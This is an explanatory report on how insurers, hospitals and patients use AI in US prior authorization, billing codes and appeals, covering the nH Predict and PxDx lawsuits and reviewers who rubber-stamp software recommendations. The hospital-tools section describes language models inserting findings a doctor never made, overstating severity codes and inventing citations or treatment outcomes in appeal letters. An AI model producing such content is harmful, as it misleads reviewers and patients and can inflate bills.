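# AI agents on both sides of health insurance claims and medical bills

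## What insurers and hospitals dispute, and where software has entered

American hospitals collect most of their money from a payer other than the patient, which may be a private insurer, an employer's health plan or a public programme such as Medicare, the federal insurance for people aged 65 and over. Before and after treatment, the payer checks whether the patient needed the care and whether the bill describes it correctly. The provider (the hospital, clinic or clinician that delivers and bills for the care) answers the payer's objections. Clerks, nurses and doctors have long done this work by form, fax and telephone. Insurers now use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of this work, to process and judge requests, while hospitals use it to prepare claims and patients use it to write appeals, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief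 from a health-policy research organisation.

### One hospital stay, from request to final payment

An invented case shows where insurers and hospitals disagree. A 58-year-old woman with private insurance has had repeated infections of the colon, and her surgeon wants to remove the damaged part. Her plan requires prior authorization, which means the hospital must get the insurer's permission before operating or risk not being paid. Another plan might not require it. *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held with insurers, hospitals and software firms, cites a count of more than 5,000 procedure codes for which at least one of four large insurers requires authorization. All four require it for only 3% of those codes.

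The hospital sends its request with extracts from the patient's record. A nurse at the payer compares them with the plan's criteria for medical necessity, the test of whether a patient needs the care. Insurers call this utilization review, and they do it before treatment, during a stay (concurrent review) or afterward. The extracts do not show that antibiotics have failed, so the payer denies the request. The surgeon then asks for a peer-to-peer call, in which the treating doctor argues for the treatment by phone with a doctor who works for the payer. She describes three courses of antibiotics missing from the extracts, and the payer's doctor approves the operation.

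If he had refused, the patient or the hospital could have filed an appeal, a formal request that the payer reconsider. If the appeal failed, the patient could have asked for external review, in which a reviewer independent of the plan decides. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended that option to everyone with private coverage. Few people request external review. According to PHTI, health plans initially deny about one authorization request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, the branch of Medicare that private insurers run, patients and providers appeal only 12% of denials, and 82% of those appeals succeed at least in part. People probably appeal the cases they expect to win, so the 82% figure can't be applied to all denials.

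The operation goes ahead. Two days later the patient runs a fever, her blood pressure drops, and she spends a night in intensive care. The surgeon writes "sepsis", a life-threatening reaction to infection, in her record. After she goes home, a hospital coder translates the record into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures.

The codes set the payment. Medicare and many private insurers pay for hospital stays by diagnosis-related group: they sort stays into types and make one payment per type, whatever the number of days or tests in the usual case. Each group has a weight that reflects how costly such stays are on average, and the payment is the hospital's base rate multiplied by that weight. Suppose that the base rate is $8,000 (this figure and the weights are invented):

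| Type of stay | Weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Colon surgery, no complication | 1.7 | $13,600 |
| Colon surgery with a complication | 2.5 | $20,000 |
| Colon surgery with a major complication, such as sepsis | 4.8 | $38,400 |

The hospital files a claim, its coded request for payment, in the $38,400 group. The payer's reviewer reads the laboratory results, concludes that the patient had a wound infection but never had sepsis, and pays $20,000. Paying for a cheaper code than the one billed is called downcoding. If the reviewer is right, the hospital has upcoded, meaning it billed a costlier code than the care or the record justifies. Honest people can disagree because doctors use more than one definition of sepsis. The hospital appeals with a letter citing the blood pressure readings and lactate levels. Months later the payer gives in and sends the remaining $18,400. If it had not, the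 contract between the two companies would have determined the next step, since external review exists mainly for patients whose plan has refused coverage.

### Coverage, code and price

The hospital and the payer argued over coverage for that stay (whether the plan would pay for the operation at all) and over the code (which type of stay it was). They had agreed on the price, the $8,000 base rate, in a contract before the patient arrived.

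In coverage disputes, PHTI distinguishes requests that fail on administrative grounds, such as a missing document or a mismatched member number, from clinically contentious ones, where the file is complete but the doctors still disagree. Staff can fix an administrative failure by completing or correcting the paperwork, but a clinical disagreement requires judgment, often through a peer-to-peer call, and costs more to resolve. Staff often cannot tell which kind they have until the review has started, because a data error can hide the clinical question. In the invented case, the denial looked clinical but came from a gap in the paperwork.

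In disputes over coverage and codes, one party asserts in a filing that the facts meet a written criterion, the other replies that they do not, and each cites the record. PHTI describes how a payer's system could respond to a request for 18 physical therapy sessions by approving 12 at once and listing what else is needed for the other six. The 12 comes from a guideline rather than from bargaining, even though the result resembles a compromise.

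Insurers and hospitals haggle over price, with offers, counteroffers and threats to walk away. A hospital that raises its base rate from $8,000 to $8,400 gains 5% on every stay the contract covers, without changing any patient records. When a hospital is outside the plan's network, no contract sets the price, so the two sides may bargain over the bill after treatment. Some of these cases go to arbitration.

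### What each party stands to gain

An insurer that collects a fixed premium keeps, within legal limits, what it does not pay out. It therefore gains from refusing care that its criteria exclude and from paying claims under billing codes that pay less. Two things weaken this incentive. First, reviewing claims costs money, so an insurer can also save by approving clear cases quickly. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes insurers as having incentives in both directions. Second, according to KFF, most workers with insurance through their jobs are in plans where the employer bears the cost of claims. In those plans the insurer usually works for a fee, and the employer gains or loses from the insurer's decisions.

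A hospital gains from each approval and from each higher-paying billing code that the record supports, and it loses money when payment is delayed. Insurers and hospitals describe the same software in ways that fit their financial interests. CNA, a news broadcaster, reported in March 2026 that Sarah London, chief executive of the insurer Centene, had complained to investors about emergency departments where patients with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis". In the same report, the finance chief of HCA Healthcare, the largest listed hospital chain, presented its AI tools as a response to "growing denial and underpayment activities from the payers". Both executives answer to shareholders, and neither remark includes a count of cases.

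Patients and hospitals both want the payer to cover care, but a patient may be better off if the payer wins a dispute over the code. Suppose the woman in the example owes 20% of the bill. She pays $4,000 if her stay is assigned to the middle group and $7,680 if it is assigned to the sepsis group, unless she reaches her plan's yearly limit first. She takes no part in the dispute that determines which amount she owes. When a payer refuses to pay at all, the patient can lose both time and money. Carroll (2025), in a presentation to state insurance legislators, cites a KFF survey of people whose claims an insurer had denied: 26% reported significant delays in treatment, 24% could not get the recommended care, and 55% paid more than they had expected. The survey records what happened after a denial, but it cannot separate the effect of the denial from that of the illness.

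### Rules, predictions, drafts and agents

People in the industry use "AI" for programs that work in quite different ways. The oldest apply fixed rules written by a person, such as rejecting a claim if the operation is on a list and the claim has no authorization number. The same claim always gets the same answer, and anyone who has the rule can check the answer. Insurers used decision trees of this kind to approve treatment long before the current interest in AI.

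A predictive model learns patterns from past cases and uses them to score new ones. A hospital's model might estimate a 70% chance that the payer will deny the colon claim, and the billing office would then check the claim before sending it. The score comes with no reason that either side could dispute. Insurers use the same type of model to sort incoming claims.

Language models can summarize a 300-page record, draft a justification of medical necessity or write an appeal letter. The main example in hospitals is the ambient scribe, which records a consultation and writes the clinical note from it. This matters to billing because coders work from the notes. A person normally reads a drafting tool's text before it goes out.

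An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Given the downcoded claim, an agent could log in to the payer's website, find the reason for the lower payment, get the lab results, write and file the appeal, and call a week later to check on it. A single product may combine all four types, with a rule for when the agent must stop and bring in a person.

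### How many insurers and hospitals use it

The fullest count of AI use among insurers is the *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state regulators work together. Sixteen states sent out the survey on October 31, 2024, with answers due by January 22, 2025. They required answers from insurers with more than $250 million in premiums or a significant share of a market in one of those states. Of the 93 companies that took part, 78 (84%) said they used AI or machine learning in some part of their health insurance business, which includes marketing and fraud detection.

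We can learn little about language models from that 84%. Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner notes in a memorandum, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), that the survey deliberately counted generalized linear models, which are ordinary statistical methods that insurers used well before the current wave of AI.

The figures for single tasks need more care. Mello and colleagues report that 37% of the insurers used AI for prior authorization, 44% for claims adjudication (deciding whether and how much to pay) and 56% for utilization management. The counts in the survey give those percentages only if one adds the insurers that expected to start within a year:

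| Task | Already in production | Expected within a year | In production, share of 93 | Both, share of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 | 16 | 19% | 37% |
| Claims adjudication | 31 | 10 | 33% | 44% |
| Utilization, severity and quality management | 42 | 10 | 45% | 56% |

Humphreys gives another pair of figures, 29% for prior authorization and 62% for claims adjudication. They match the number of insurers with AI in production divided by only the number that used or planned to use AI for that task. The survey's answers are also inconsistent. Eighteen companies reported AI in production for prior authorization in general, but in the questions on individual policies, 29 reported tools in production that review such requests for approval. These answers suggest that between a fifth and a third of these insurers were using AI for prior authorization at the start of 2025.

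Of the 76 surveyed companies that sell individual policies, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review authorization requests for approval, and nine to review them for denial. Nine reported the same for negotiating prices with out-of-network providers, and all nine said that the negotiation required human intervention. The insurers were reporting on their own practices to their regulators, although the states had agreed not to use the answers to judge compliance. The survey excluded Medicare Advantage and self-funded employer plans, which are a large part of the market.

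Newer surveys report more use of AI but have weaker samples. DataSpring's *2025 CAQH Index Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chartbook Module* (2025) asked organisations in the summer of 2025 whether anyone there had used AI for a list of tasks. Nearly 60% of medical plans reported using AI. Fewer plans answered the question about tasks, and 78% of those said they processed prior authorization requests with AI. Every percentage for medical plans' tasks is a multiple of one ninth, which suggests that only about nine plans answered that question. Cotiviti's *2026 Healthcare AI Readiness Index* (2026) reports that 97% of payers and 93% of providers are "piloting or actively using AI". Cotiviti sells software to payers, and its figures count a small trial the same as a system that handles every claim.

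The best available figure on the use of agents comes from McKinsey, a consultancy that advises on such projects. In its survey of American healthcare leaders in the last quarter of 2025, half said their organisations had implemented generative AI, the kind that drafts text. Only 19% said they had implemented agents, and another 51% were testing them. The question covered agents for any purpose, so the share using them to dispute claims was presumably smaller.

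ASTP (2025), the federal health department's technology office, analyzed survey responses from 2,080 hospitals for 2024 and found that 71% used predictive AI connected to their electronic records, up from 66% a year before. Use for billing grew fastest, by 25 percentage points, rising from 36% to 61% according to Healthcare Brew's *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing* (2025). DataSpring reports that only 17% of hospitals used AI of any kind in 2024, and 58% in 2025. Differences in wording alone can't explain so large a gap for 2024, and ASTP's figure deserves more trust because its sample is larger.

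Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025) estimates that American healthcare bought $1.4 billion of AI in 2025, nearly three times the amount in 2024. Most of the spending came from hospitals, with health systems accounting for about $1 billion, outpatient providers for $280 million and payers for $50 million. By product, $600 million went to ambient scribes and $450 million to coding and billing. The estimate is based on a survey of more than 700 executives in August and September 2025 and Menlo's own analysis of sellers' revenue. Menlo is a venture capital firm that benefits from a fast-growing market, since it has stakes in several of the companies that sell these tools, including a prior authorization start-up.

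Menlo's definition also lowers its estimate of insurers' spending. It counts only generative AI made for healthcare, which excludes predictive models, general chatbots and tools that companies build for themselves on rented models. CNA reported that UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, hopes to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI in 2026, about thirty times what Menlo estimates all payers together spent a year earlier. But UnitedHealth's figure covers AI of every kind, and the company's executives say the insurance unit has spent mainly on customer service, so the figure doesn't measure spending on claims disputes either.

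## How insurers' tools sort claims, and what the human reviewer does

An insurer's software handles a request in much the same order as the clerks and nurses who used to do all the work. In the invented case of the colon operation, the hospital's request arrives through a website, an electronic link or a fax, and a program sorts it into fields such as member number, procedure code and date. The software can then settle a good deal by fixed rules, without a person. It can confirm that the woman belongs to the plan and that the operation requires authorization, and it can send the request back if a field is empty. A returned request delays her operation before anyone has judged whether she needs it.

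The next step is to pull the clinical facts out of the paperwork. Insurers can't see patients' records directly. They rely on summaries, often prepared by non-clinical staff at hospitals and doctors' offices, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, an account of the research by Mello and colleagues. A language model can read the attached pages and list the infections, scans and drugs, but it makes no decision at this stage. If the hospital left out a fact or the model missed it, every later step goes ahead without it, as happened with the three courses of antibiotics.

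Software then compares the list with the plan's criteria. If the plan requires two documented infections and a failed course of antibiotics, the software can mark each criterion as met, not met or not found. "Not found" may mean only that a page is missing, so software that treats it as "not met" can raise a clinical objection when the paperwork is merely incomplete.

If the file meets every criterion, the insurer can let the software approve the request immediately, without a nurse or doctor seeing it. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* describes one such arrangement for radiology. Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals, sends requests to a national payer and gets an answer within an hour, with no human involved on either side. Ensemble claims a "92% success rate" but doesn't explain what counts as success.

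The remaining requests go to people, usually a nurse first and then a doctor. The nurse can approve a request or ask for more records. Software can set the order of the queue and choose the reviewer without anyone's approval. It may also attach a summary of the file and a recommendation.

Software normally has no formal authority to refuse a claim on medical grounds, though it can draft the denial letter. As Mello and colleagues note, the law requires many plans to have a medical professional review every denial. An administrative refusal needs no medical judgment, so software can issue one by applying a fixed rule. For example, a patient who is suing Cigna was told that the code for her procedure was "missing or invalid".

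After the hospital treats the patient, its claim passes through a similar sequence, and software can pay a routine claim by itself. The insurer can also audit claims it has already paid. A predictive model scores each one by how likely it is that the record doesn't support the billed code. The insurer then asks the hospital for the records of the highest-scoring stays and reclaims any overpayment. The model can select these stays without human help. But someone has to compare the woman's laboratory results with one of the competing definitions to conclude that she never had sepsis, and insurers say they leave such judgments to people.

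### Whether routing a request amounts to denying it

Wayne DeVeydt, UnitedHealth Group's finance chief, told reporters in July 2026 that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. TechTarget reports that Cigna and Aetna also say they never use AI to deny claims or care. Stacie Sutter is a vice president at Ensemble, which works for hospitals that want insurers to pay. She accepts that these statements are technically true, but objects that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway" and in what condition they reach a clinician. She does not give a count of cases.

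To test Sutter's objection, suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Software approves 700, and clinicians read the other 300 and refuse 70. The overall refusal rate is 7%, about the level in Medicare Advantage, where plans approved more than 93% of requests between 2019 and 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy. As Sutter says, every refusal comes from the group that the software sent to clinicians, where the rate is 23%. But the same clinicians might have refused the same 70 if they had read all 1,000, in which case the software's only effect was to spare 700 patients a wait.

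Routing harms a patient with a good case if it delays her treatment or if the clinician treats the routing itself as a reason for doubt. A reviewer who used to see clear cases mixed in with weak ones now sees only files that the software did not approve. In the example, the share of refusals on her desk has risen from 7% to 23%, and she may start to expect a problem in every file. Sutter says she is not accusing doctors of bias. Insurers could settle whether routing makes reviewers more doubtful by comparing refusal rates for similar requests with and without it, but according to Stanford Health Policy, the public has no data on whether AI makes insurers' decisions better or worse.

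"Never" is also too strong for the industry as a whole, because nine insurers in the regulators' survey were using, planning or exploring AI to review requests for denial.

Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs itself, rarely requires prior authorization. By contrast, private Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 53 million authorization decisions in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. The government is now testing AI tools on authorization requests for a limited set of services in traditional Medicare, through a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). TechTarget reports that the pilot covers six states and that opponents object to its low approval rates, which TechTarget does not specify, and to potential incentives to deny care.

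A low approval rate would not by itself show that patients are losing care they need, because the pilot targets services that Medicare suspects are overused. The number of refusals that reviewers later reverse and the contractors' payment terms would be more informative. A contractor paid a share of the spending it prevents profits from each refusal that stands, unlike one paid a flat fee per review.

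### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana concern nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days a patient will need care in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover after a hospital stay. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought for about $2.5 billion, developed the program. UnitedHealth renamed naviHealth Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The program compares a new patient with a database of about six million others, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna employee and a critic of the industry, writes that newsletter.

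An estimated stay of 20 days becomes a refusal if staff stop coverage on day 20 whatever the patient's condition. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could extend one stay but would have to shorten others to compensate.

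Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family and another family brought the suit against UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that the company stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of nH Predict. Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits the fractures, the appeals on his behalf and its refusal to cover the later care. It denies every allegation it does not expressly admit. When the plaintiffs asked who developed nH Predict, the company objected that the request rested on the "faulty premise" that the program makes coverage decisions.

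The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals, 180 reversals, and 99,800 denials that nobody re-examined. The 90% figure therefore can't give the program's error rate, although social media posts often present it as one.

The health department's inspector general has better figures on naviHealth, though they concern a different decision. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the review denied 12% of requests, with individual rates from 0.4% to 23%. naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9%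 for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, the insurers reversed 97%.

HHS OIG concludes that some patients were initially refused care they needed, but how many is harder to determine. naviHealth denied 140 of every 1,000 requests. If patients appealed 18% of those denials, the average across all the insurers, there were about 25 appeals and 24 reversals. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere between 17% and nearly 100%, depending on how many of the 115 unappealed denials were wrong. The reversals are evidence about naviHealth's refusals, but they can't be attributed to nH Predict, because the denials concerned whether to admit a patient at all and the program estimates the length of a stay.

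In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the plaintiffs pursue breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say that the company used AI instead. The remaining dispute is about whether the company kept to those documents, which the program's accuracy would not settle.

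No court has found that nH Predict made the decisions. In an *Order* (2026) dated March 9, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left that question for later and ruled on which documents UnitedHealth must hand over. These include documents on how the program works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend when care should end. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the program's data, rules or source code. The lawsuit may therefore reveal more about how people used the predictions than about how accurate the predictions were.

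The magistrate judge also cited a Senate investigation as a reason to release documents from before 2019. The investigation reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict that year. This finding doesn't show whether the program, new staff targets or some other change caused the rise.

Humana also used naviHealth and faces a similar suit in Kentucky. In August 2025 Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings allowed Humana members to pursue claims of fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract and breach of good faith, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). The members allege that Humana did not tell them it was using AI software to make coverage decisions.

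### PxDx and the 1.2 seconds

Cigna uses PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis" (Courthouse News), on claims that arrive after treatment, so the dispute is over who pays. The plaintiffs say it picks out claims where the treatment doesn't match pre-set criteria, which would make it a fixed-rule program, the oldest kind. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors reject these claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening a patient's file. Their best-known figure comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which cited documents in reporting that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna calls ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and says the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according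 to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

Taken at face value, 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each add up to 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 72 doctors working full time for the two months. If doctors signed in batches, the 1.2 seconds is an average over the batch, and nobody looked at any single claim for that long. Signing in batches is defensible when a doctor has approved the rule in advance and the claim plainly fails it. But the patients are suing because, they say, their plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity.

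The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) contains one finding of fact about PxDx, which is that the program played no part in the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer swore that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and had sent none to these three, and the plaintiffs produced no evidence against this. The judge dismissed the three plaintiffs' challenges to the program.

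He also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*. The remaining plaintiffs may still argue that Cigna breached its fiduciary duty to run the plan by its terms and in the members' interest, and that it broke California's unfair competition law. At this stage the judge decides only whether the claims are plausible, so the 1.2-second figure remains an allegation.

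All three lawsuits are now approaching class certification, the ruling that would let a few named patients sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The Humana dates come from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026), and the UnitedHealth dates come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). On September 1 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) postponed one of the UnitedHealth deadlines and asked both sides to propose new dates for the others. The Cigna date is the one both sides requested in August in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also mentions a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut.

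| Insurer and program | Claims still alive | Request for class certification due |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth, nH Predict | Breach of contract; breach of good faith | December 31, 2026, subject to the new proposals |
| Humana, nH Predict | Fraud; unjust enrichment; breach of contract; breach of good faith | October 15, 2026 |
| Cigna, PxDx | Breach of fiduciary duty; unfair competition | October 29, 2026, if the court agrees |

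A trial is some way off. The May order has the UnitedHealth case ready for trial in December 2027.

### What the Stanford researchers expect AI to improve

Mello and colleagues published their full analysis, "The AI Arms Race in Health Insurance Utilization Review", in *Health Affairs* in January 2026. They draw on research into how insurers and hospitals use AI and on their own ethical assessments of tools at Stanford Health Care, a hospital system. Because those assessments covered hospitals' tools, their concerns about insurers' reviewers are based on other people's reporting and on inference.

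They see three main benefits. Software can approve clearly allowable requests in full, which shortens the wait for patients and leaves reviewers more time for difficult files. It can help hospital staff send complete requests, so fewer are denied because of a missing document. It can also make appeals cheaper by picking out the denials that an insurer is most likely to reverse and drafting the letters. More appeals would correct more mistakes and might discourage insurers from making doubtful denials.

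Some of these benefits can turn into harms. A model that learns from an insurer's past decisions will treat the wrongful denials among them as correct. A tool that predicts which appeals will succeed learns from the insurer's past behavior, so if hospitals use it to decide what to appeal, an insurer that never reverses a denial will face fewer appeals. The researchers also point out that tools that estimate when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on whether anyone at home can help. A doctor or a relative could supply that fact, but it would help only if the reviewer is willing to depart from the estimate.

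They worry most about what they call a "toothless" human in the loop. When a tool gathers the evidence and writes the summary, the reviewer may have a "right" answer in mind before opening the file. Her employer may also be pressing her to follow the recommendation. Hospitals and doctors often can't tell that this has happened, since fewer than a quarter of insurers tell them when AI has been used. Mello complains that insurers consider themselves "wrongfully vilified" but haven't released the information that would support their case.

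### Why a reviewer may only confirm the machine

A heavy workload can rule out disagreement even if no manager asks for agreement. Suppose that a doctor has 360 minutes a day for files, after her calls and breaks, and that the software has recommended refusing each one. Confirming the refusal takes 4 minutes: she reads the summary, checks the criteria and signs. Overruling it takes 14, because she has to open the record, find the relevant passage and justify her decision. All of these numbers are invented. If she overrules a share *d* of the recommendations, her average time per file is

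4 + 10*d* minutes.

With 60 files a day, the reviewer has 6 minutes for each and can overrule at most 20% of the recommendations. With 80 files, she has 4.5 minutes for each and can overrule at most 5%. With 90, she has 4 minutes for each and must work late to overrule any. By setting the number of files, her employer limits how often she can overrule the recommendations, whether or not it means to.

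The calculation is still too generous, because it assumes she can tell from the summary which recommendations are wrong. A summary that leaves out the failed antibiotics will look like a sound basis for refusal. She would have to open the record every time to catch the omission. At 14 minutes per file, she would finish 25 a day. An insurer that had been giving her 80 files a day would need about three times as many doctors.

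Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses every complex one without an AI summary of the file or a recommendation to deny. This would keep the AI's output from anchoring the reviewer's judgment, but a good summary of a 300-page record may lead a tired doctor to a page she would otherwise miss. One compromise would be to keep a searchable record with links to the original pages, and to withhold the recommendation until the doctor has entered a provisional decision.

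### What evidence would show independent review

The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is easy to collect but hard to interpret. A doctor who overrules 2% of recommendations may be working with excellent software, or she may not be reading the files. An insurer could find out by giving the same closed cases, where no patient's care is at stake, to two groups of doctors and showing only one group a recommendation to refuse. If that group refused 45% of the cases and the other refused 30%, the recommendation would account for the difference of 15 percentage points. The insurer could also remove a decisive fact from some of the summaries and count how many doctors found it in the record.

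Computer logs would show whether a reviewer opened the record before signing and how long she kept it open, though not whether she thought about it. The rules on pay and discipline also affect whether her review is independent. Reviewers who face discipline for departing from a prediction, as naviHealth's staff reportedly did, are not independent of it, however long they spend on each file.

Sutter asks insurers to publish approval, denial and reversal rates for each type of service, with separate figures for requests that software routed to clinicians and requests that it did not. This would help hospitals see which services get the most scrutiny. It would not show whether unappealed denials were correct, a limitation shared by the plaintiffs' 90% and the inspector general's 97%. To find out, outside doctors would have to take a random sample of unappealed denials and decide each one from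 the full record, without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision.

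## How hospitals' and patients' tools write requests, bills and appeals

An insurer's reviewer can judge only what the hospital sends, and software now writes a growing part of it. One program turns the doctor's conversation with the patient into a note. Another suggests billing codes from the note, a third estimates whether the insurer will deny the claim, and a fourth drafts the appeal. A hospital may use one of these or all four. If it connects them, each program works from what the previous one produced, so a mistake in the note can end up in the appeal.

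| Program | Input | Output | Who signs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe | Recording of the visit | Clinical note | The doctor | A missing detail, or a finding the doctor never made |
| Coding assistant | Note and test results | Suggested codes | A hospital coder approves them, and the hospital files the claim | A code that is too severe or contradicts another |
| Denial predictor | Draft claim and the payer's past decisions | Risk score, sometimes with a list of missing evidence | Nobody; billing staff decide what to do | A score based on rules the payer has since changed |
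| Appeal writer | Denial letter, plan criteria and record | Draft letter | The doctor, appeals staff or the patient | An overstated fact, or a citation that doesn't support the argument |

### From the visit to the claim

One word in a doctor's note may lead an insurer to refuse a request. *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization* (Collins, 2026) describes a surgeon, Yolanda Troublefield, who asked an insurer to approve removing an eight-year-old's adenoids and placing ear tubes because of repeated ear infections. The insurer refused. The diagnosis in her note was "recurrent otitis media", but the plan for that day's visit said "acute otitis media" to explain an antibiotic. Troublefield believes the insurer's language model read only the second phrase. This is her inference, and a hurried nurse could have made the same mistake.

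Some tools tailor documents to the patient's insurer from the start. Bradford Bichey, a nose and sinus specialist in Indiana, developed one called Blue, which produces a clinical note and an authorization document. If someone says "United" during the visit, the program prepares a document that follows UnitedHealthcare's published requirements. For an examination of the nose with a camera, the document might state that "routine anterior examination was insufficient" to see the deeper passage. Bichey says he hasn't needed a peer-to-peer call in two years. His company owns the product, and he doesn't say how many requests he has made.

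The sentence about the routine examination is a statement about what the doctor found. If it is true, including it may spare the patient a denial over paperwork. But a program could also add such a sentence only because the insurer requires it. If the doctor signs without noticing, the record contains a false finding, and the coding assistant and the appeal writer will both use it as evidence. The coder and the appeals staff were not at the visit, so the doctor has to catch the error.

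Omissions are harder to spot than false statements. *Completeness and Quality of Neurology Referral Letters* tested a language model on invented patients and found gaps in 36 of 50 letters, mostly in the history and the physical examination. Writing a referral is a different task from recording a visit, so the figure can't be used as an error rate for scribes. Still, a gap in the history led the insurer to deny the colon operation.

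The best evidence on coding errors comes from *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2026), in which ChatGPT-5 wrote 29 letters for kidney patients' drugs with instructions to choose the most specific diagnosis codes. Six letters had coding errors. The most common error was coding patients as having stage 3b chronic kidney disease when their test results indicated the milder stage 3a. Overstating severity in this way on a hospital claim could amount to upcoding, because severity can raise the payment. A sample of 29 letters is too small to show whether the model generally overstates severity.

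A denial predictor estimates how likely a payer is to refuse a claim, so a valid claim can get a high risk score if the payer often refuses claims of that kind. The score is useful if it prompts the billing office to attach a missing lab result. But if staff respond by choosing a lower-paying code, the hospital gives up money it has earned.

### One appeal, step by step

Suppose the surgeon in the colon case uses an appeal-writing program instead of calling the payer's doctor. The program first reads the denial letter, which gives the reason as "no documented failure of antibiotic treatment". It then finds the matching criterion in the plan's policy, which requires two documented infections and a failed course of antibiotics.

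Next it searches the record and retrieves three passages. Scans from January and March each show an infection, and according to a clinic note from late March, fever and pain returned eight days after the patient finished her antibiotics. It then drafts an argument that the request meets both parts of the criterion, matches each passage to a part, and attaches the pages. The draft also cites a surgical guideline and a clinical trial.

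Now suppose the record lists three antibiotic prescriptions but describes the result of only one. The model fills the gap with what usually happens before such an operation and writes that "all three courses failed". The letter didn't need the claim, since one failed course meets the criterion, and a reviewer who notices that the record doesn't support it may distrust the rest. Software could require every statement about the patient to link to a page in the record, but here the link would lead to a prescription, which doesn't show whether the drug worked. The surgeon should catch the error, because she is signing the letter and can ask the patient.

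The guideline and the trial need a separate check. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined references that chatbots supplied on intensive care for brain conditions. More than half contained an error, and more than one in four matched no real publication. Many of the invented ones had plausible authors and journal names. A database search will show that a paper doesn't exist, but someone has to open a real paper to find out that it's on the wrong subject. One of the kidney letters supported a drug that lowers phosphate with a trial of an anemia drug, and another used data on a different drug from the one requested.

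### How well language models write the letters

In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) write letters for 45 invented cases. The models' average scores were between 11.7 and 12 out of 12 on a scale covering accuracy, argument and structure. Awan and Raza found no invented clinical facts in the 135 letters. However, the letters tended to omit billing codes and how long the doctor wanted the authorization to last, both of which a payer may need to process a request.

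The scores were high partly because the task was easy. The prompt contained the diagnosis code and the full treatment history, so the models only had to repeat them, whereas a hospital's tool has to find them in a long record. ChatGPT-5 had to choose its own codes for the kidney letters and made errors in a fifth of them. Its reasoning was much better, with 26 of the 29 letters rated strong. Neither study sent letters to an insurer, so neither tested whether good letters win approvals.

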